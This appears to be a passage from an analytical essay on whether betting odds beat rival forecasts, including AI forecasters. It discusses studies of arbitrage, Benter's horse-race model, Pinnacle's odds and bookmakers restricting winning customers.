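News reports about AI forecasting mostly compare AI systems with people rather than with betting odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, said that the AI system Cassi had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, but that the evidence fitted parity better than outperformance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, while the AI systems kept improving.

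Metaculus has run newer contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished only slightly ahead of the ten best AI systems, a difference that could easily be luck. The professionals had won by a wide margin in the first half of 2025.

These results do not settle whether AI systems can beat market prices. An AI system that matches superforecasters on ForecastBench beats the market prices there only if the superforecasters do. Dominus mentions a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, that system relied, by its own description, on services that track market prices, so the similar performance is unsurprising.

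### Where odds are still the forecast to beat

| Subject | Forecast to beat | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Football results | Closing odds | The best AI systems can look up the odds |
| Exact football scores | A statistical model of goals | Two seasons, and a crude conversion of the odds |
| Presidential and Senate elections | Exchange prices | One election year, with closely linked results |
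| US House districts | A poll-based model | 24 races over six days |
| Inflation and unemployment | Exchange prices, at least level with surveyed economists | Little evidence from unusual economic conditions |
| Flu | The combined expert forecast | 16 weeks of one season |
| Measles | Extrapolation from past cases | Four months |
| General news questions | The market price, perhaps improved by superforecasters or a specialised AI system | Many of the prices involve no real money |

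Odds tend to be less accurate than rival forecasts where little money is at stake, where margins are high, or where experts have good data and few of them bet. These conditions often occur together, so we can't tell from these comparisons which matters most. The House markets, for example, were both small and only a few days old. Low trading volume and high margins are useful warnings because both are visible before the event. A market with $20,000 in it deserves much less trust than one with $20 million, especially when a research group publishes its own forecast of the same number.

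## Attempts to profit by betting against the odds

Researchers can also test a forecast by betting on it. A bettor can make money with a forecast worse than the odds, or by finding one bookmaker whose price is out of line with everyone else's, so steady winnings don't disprove the claim that no public forecast is better than the odds.

### Why profit and accuracy differ

The table shows two bettors who each stake the same amount on every bet. The booksum is 1.048 in both cases.

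| | Worse forecast, profit | Better forecast, loss |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of the player backed | 50% | 52% |
| Normalised probability | 45% | 50% |
| Bettor's forecast | 60% | 53.5% |
| Decimal odds | 2.12 | 1.909 |
| Average profit the bettor expects | 27% | 2.1% |
| Actual average profit | 6.1% | −0.7% |

The first bettor's forecast is wrong by ten percentage points, while the odds are wrong by only five. The bet still makes money because the bettor backs a player whom the odds underrate. The second bettor's forecast is closer to the truth than the odds are, but a 52% chance is too small to overcome the bookmaker's margin.

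The first bettor's profit depends on staking the same amount every time. With Kelly stakes based on the 60% forecast, each bet would typically shrink the bankroll by about 1.9%.

*Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?* (Wunderlich and Memmert, 2020) showed that two forecasters can each profit at the other's odds. If the first bettor above became a bookmaker and posted odds based on the 60% forecast, with the same booksum, the original bookmaker could back the other player at 2.39 and earn 19% on average. Each can profit as the bettor because a bettor chooses which bets to take, while a bookmaker has to set odds for every outcome.

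The doctoral thesis *Sports forecasting* (Wunderlich, 2022) describes a simulation in which the bookmaker and the bettor both made random errors, with varying correlation between them. When the errors were equally large on average, the bettor almost always made a profit, but the profit shrank as their errors became more correlated. A model that copies the bookmaker's methods may therefore earn less than an equally accurate one that makes different mistakes.

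Luck can also produce impressive returns. Wunderlich and Memmert placed random bets on real women's tennis matches and found that a return of 10% over 100 bets, or 15% over 50, could easily be due to chance.

A profit that is too large and lasting to be luck shows that the odds lack some information. As with the newspaper columnist in the earlier example, combining the first bettor's forecast with the odds would give a better forecast than the odds alone. If the bettor's forecast gets a weight of one third, the combined forecast is exactly 50%.

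### Combining a model with the public's odds

William Benter used such a combination to bet on horse races in Hong Kong. Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a report first published in 1994, describes the method. A statistical model first estimates each horse's chance of winning from racing data. A second step combines that estimate, f, with the probability from the betting pool, π:

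cᵢ = fᵢ^α πᵢ^β / Σ fⱼ^α πⱼ^β

The bettor chooses α and β to fit the results of past races, so this is an encompassing test like those described earlier. Benter found that both forecasts contributed, and reported substantial profits over five years of betting. The public had missed some of the information in the racing data but had used other information that was missing from the model.

Including the odds also helps a bettor avoid horses that the model overrates. A bettor using a model backs horses that it rates more highly than the public does. Sometimes the public is wrong about these horses, but sometimes it has noticed a problem that isn't in the model's data, such as a horse looking unwell. A bettor who relied on the model alone would back too many horses with such problems.

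The advantage has to be large because pool operators take a big cut. Suppose the model gives a horse a 70% chance in a two-horse race and the public gives it 60%. If α and β are both one half, the combined estimate is 65.2%. After a cut of 18%, a winning bet returns 1.37 times the stake, so backing the horse loses 11% of the stake on average. To break even, the bettor needs horses whose combined probability is at least 22% higher than the public's, such as 12.2% instead of 10%.

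### Betting against the odd one out

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, did not build a forecasting model. They assumed that the average odds across as many as 32 bookmakers were accurate, and looked for a single firm offering much more. Their rule was to bet when

highest odds > 1 / (1/average odds − 0.05)

If the average odds on a home win are 2.20, the inverse is 45.5%. Subtracting five percentage points leaves 40.5%, so the rule requires odds above 2.47. In the data, home teams at that average price won about 42% of the time, so a bet at 2.47 should earn about 4%.

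| Stage | Period | Bets | Profit at $50 a bet | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with closing odds | 2005–2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% |
| Simulation with odds 1 to 5 hours before the match | September 2015–February 2016 | 6,994 | $34,932 | 9.9% |
| Live odds, no money staked | March–April 2016 | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% |
| Real money | April–September 2016 | 265 | $957.50 | 8.5% |

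The first simulation is strong evidence that the rule picked out generous odds. Random bets at the highest available odds lost 3.3%, and Kaunitz and colleagues calculated that the rule's profit would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries. They had chosen the five-point threshold by trying several values on historical data, which may have inflated the result slightly.

The real bets are much weaker evidence. At odds of around 2.3, luck typically moves the return on 265 bets up or down by about seven percentage points. Even when Kaunitz and colleagues added the 407 trial bets, a random strategy had a 1 in 11 chance of doing as well. The reported return of 8.5% also does not match the profit of $957.50, which is 7.2% of 265 stakes of $50. Some stakes may have been smaller, because bookmakers began to limit them.

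Within a few months of the first real bets, several bookmakers were delaying bets for manual inspection, refusing them or offering to accept only part of the stake. William Hill cut one $50 bet to about $24, and Sportingbet offered to take $1.25. The researchers gave up and called the market "rigged" against successful customers.

They also concluded that the football betting market is inefficient. The individual prices they bet on were inefficient, but their method worked only because the average odds were a good forecast. Their result therefore supports using average odds as a benchmark, and is not evidence that a rival forecaster can beat those odds.

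The outlying bookmakers were partly right, however. The average odds implied that 45.9% of the bets in the first simulation would win, but only 44.4% did. Random bets won exactly as often as the average odds implied, so the shortfall seems to come from choosing outliers. When one firm offered unusually long odds on a team, the team's chances were probably a little worse than the other firms thought.

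### Treating Pinnacle's odds as the truth

*A view from the Pinnacle*, a blog post from the 2025–26 season, describes a similar test that uses one sharp bookmaker instead of an average. It takes Pinnacle's odds from Buchdahl's football archive and removes the margin to estimate each probability. It then simulates a $1 bet whenever the best odds at another bookmaker would give a positive expected return if Pinnacle's probability were right. For example, if Pinnacle's odds imply fair odds of 6.50 on West Ham and another bookmaker offers 7.00, the expected return is 7.7%.

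| Pinnacle odds used | Bets | Expected return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier odds, since 2012–13 | 31,247 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Closing odds, since 2019–20 | 23,418 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Closing odds, since 2023–24 only | 6,806 | 4.2% | 1.9% |

The earlier odds date from Friday afternoon for weekend matches and Tuesday afternoon for midweek ones. The result for these odds is impressive because the test covers only cases where another firm disagreed with Pinnacle. If the true probability lay a fraction w of the way from Pinnacle's estimate to the other firm's inverse odds, the actual return would be 1 − w times the expected return. For the earlier odds, w is about 5%, so Pinnacle was almost entirely right in these disagreements.

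For closing odds since 2023–24, the same calculation gives a w of about 55%. Pinnacle may have become less accurate, but luck is also a plausible explanation. If the bets were at odds of around 3, luck would typically move the return on 6,806 of them by about 1.7 percentage points, and a gap of 2.3 points or more would occur about one time in six. The author also chose the starting season after seeing where the results began to worsen, which makes a bad run easier to find. In the three English divisions below the Premier League, the closing-odds return was higher than expected (7.5% against 4.0%), which may also be luck.

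*A view from the Pinnacle* mentions another possible cause, which Buchdahl has discussed. Some customers bet at Pinnacle only to offset a bet at another bookmaker. These bets don't reflect what the customers think will happen, so the closing odds may become less accurate if Pinnacle moves its odds in response. Informed bettors may also have taken some of their business elsewhere. Several more seasons of results would help show whether the closing odds have become less accurate at all.

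Even if there is, these bets do not show that anyone can beat Pinnacle at its own prices, because they were all placed with other bookmakers and their profits came from those firms' generous odds.

### Profits without a forecast

Sometimes bookmakers disagree so much that a bettor can profit whatever the result, without having an opinion about the match. This is called arbitrage. For example, if one firm offers 2.10 on one tennis player and another offers 2.05 on the opponent, the inverse odds add up to 0.964. Someone who divides £100 between the two bets in proportion to the inverse odds gets back £103.73 whoever wins.

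In *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch of 12,782 European football matches. Arbitrage between bookmakers was possible in only 0.8% of them. When the researchers added the Betfair exchange, where a bettor could bet against an outcome on which a bookmaker offered generous odds, the figure rose to 19.2%. Almost all of the profit came from the bets placed with bookmakers.

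Those odds lacked precise timestamps, so some of the opportunities may never have existed. Grant and colleagues instead collected different firms' odds within 30 seconds of each other, for 2,132 matches in the 2012–13 season. They found arbitrage in 545 matches, about a quarter, with an average guaranteed profit of 1.4%. Almost half of these opportunities depended on one bookmaker, Stan James, which often posted unusually generous odds.

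They divided the bookmakers into "position-takers", such as Ladbrokes and William Hill, and "book-balancers", such as Pinnacle and the Asian firm SBOBet. The groups correspond roughly to retail and sharp bookmakers. The label "book-balancers" may be misleading, because the researchers did not see how much money was on each side. They found that SBOBet changed its odds far more often than Ladbrokes, but a firm that learns from informed customers would also change its odds often.

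About 84% of the arbitrage opportunities involved one retail firm and one sharp firm. To find out which was wrong, Grant and colleagues calculated the return on each half of the trade separately, with smaller stakes at longer odds. The bets at retail firms earned about 4%, and those at sharp firms lost 4.7%. The losses were close to the sharp firms' usual margins, so their odds were about as good as usual, while the retail odds were too generous.

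### How retail bookmakers can afford mistakes

Franck and colleagues suggested that some of these generous odds are deliberate. A retail bookmaker can offer good odds on a popular team to attract customers, then restrict those who bet only when the odds are too good. The offer may also help the bookmaker identify those customers.

Grant and colleagues quote an extreme example that the Guardian reported in 2016. A new Bet365 customer deposited £30,000 and lost £23,000 on horse races, and the firm raised the maximum stake that day. The next day the customer won £47,000, and Bet365 cut the limit on racing bets to £1. The customer could still play games that guaranteed the firm a margin.

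Britain's Gambling Commission has since collected data on almost 15 million active accounts at large online firms and found that 643,779 of them, or 4.3%, were under some commercial restriction (SBC News, 2025). Most often, the firm accepted only a percentage of the normal maximum stake. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* reports that the holders of almost 60% of the accounts with this kind of limit could bet no more than a tenth of the stake they wanted.

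According to the law firm Wiggin, 46.8% of restricted accounts had made a profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.4% of all active accounts. Bookmakers' restrictions therefore fell disproportionately on profitable accounts.

| | Share restricted |
|---|---|
| Accounts in profit | 7.9% |
| Accounts not in profit | 3.1% |

Winning customers were about two and a half times as likely to face restrictions, but more than nine in ten of them faced none. Many of these unrestricted winners had probably just been lucky, and a bookmaker can expect to win the money back from them. Firms also restricted some losing accounts, which suggests that they act on signs of skill before a customer has made a profit. One such sign is regularly taking odds that later shorten.

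These figures are based on accounts, and skilled bettors often have several. Skilled bettors are also likely to want to stake more than most customers, so the restrictions may block much more than 4.3% of informed money. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* found that 31.9% of almost 10,000 British bettors surveyed had faced a restriction in the previous year, but the newspaper's readers are probably keener bettors than the average account holder.

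Exchanges do not have the same reason as bookmakers to exclude winners, but they may charge them more. Grant and colleagues note that Betfair could take up to 60% of its most successful customers' profits.

### How retail firms learn from sharp prices

A retail bookmaker that turns away informed customers can still see how those customers have moved the odds at other bookmakers. *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* examines this by comparing odds at SBOBet and Ladbrokes at eight points in the last day before each match, using matches from the 2012–13 season.

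When Ladbrokes changed its odds on a favourite, it closed about half of the gap with SBOBet. The fitted equation was

new Ladbrokes odds = old odds + 0.504 × (SBOBet odds − old odds) − 0.023

If Ladbrokes offers odds of 1.70 and SBOBet offers 1.90, the equation predicts that Ladbrokes will move to about 1.78. SBOBet showed no sign of following Ladbrokes. SBOBet's odds a day before a match helped to predict Ladbrokes' closing odds, but Ladbrokes' earlier odds did not help to predict SBOBet's.

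This pattern could arise because Ladbrokes watched SBOBet, or because it reacted more slowly to the same news. In either case, the retail odds improved later. The study measured accuracy with a pseudo-R², which is based on the log score and is higher for more accurate odds.

| | One day before | At kick-off |
|---|---|---|
| SBOBet | 0.1087 | 0.1123 |
| Ladbrokes | 0.1072 | 0.1092 |

Ladbrokes' odds at kick-off were about as accurate as SBOBet's a day earlier. The differences are small, and one season has too few matches to measure them precisely. In a larger sample of 6,396 matches, Grant and colleagues found that Pinnacle scored 0.1114, SBOBet and the retail firm Bet365 both scored 0.1106, and Ladbrokes scored 0.1085.

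### Which bookmaker's odds the argument covers

The argument that informed bettors correct mistakes in the odds applies directly only where they are allowed to bet, such as at a sharp bookmaker like Pinnacle on a major football match, or on an exchange with enough money in it. It applies indirectly to a retail bookmaker's odds on the same match, to the extent that the firm follows sharp prices. A retail price close to the market average will usually be a good forecast too.

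A retail price far from other firms' prices is much less reliable. It may be out of date or a promotion, in which case it does not show what the firm believes either. Someone looking for a forecast should therefore not pick the longest odds available on each outcome, as a bettor sensibly would, because doing so tends to select prices that are wrong.

Some events, such as a small party's leadership election, may have no sharp price to follow. A retail bookmaker that limits its skilled customers then has to rely mostly on its own judgement.
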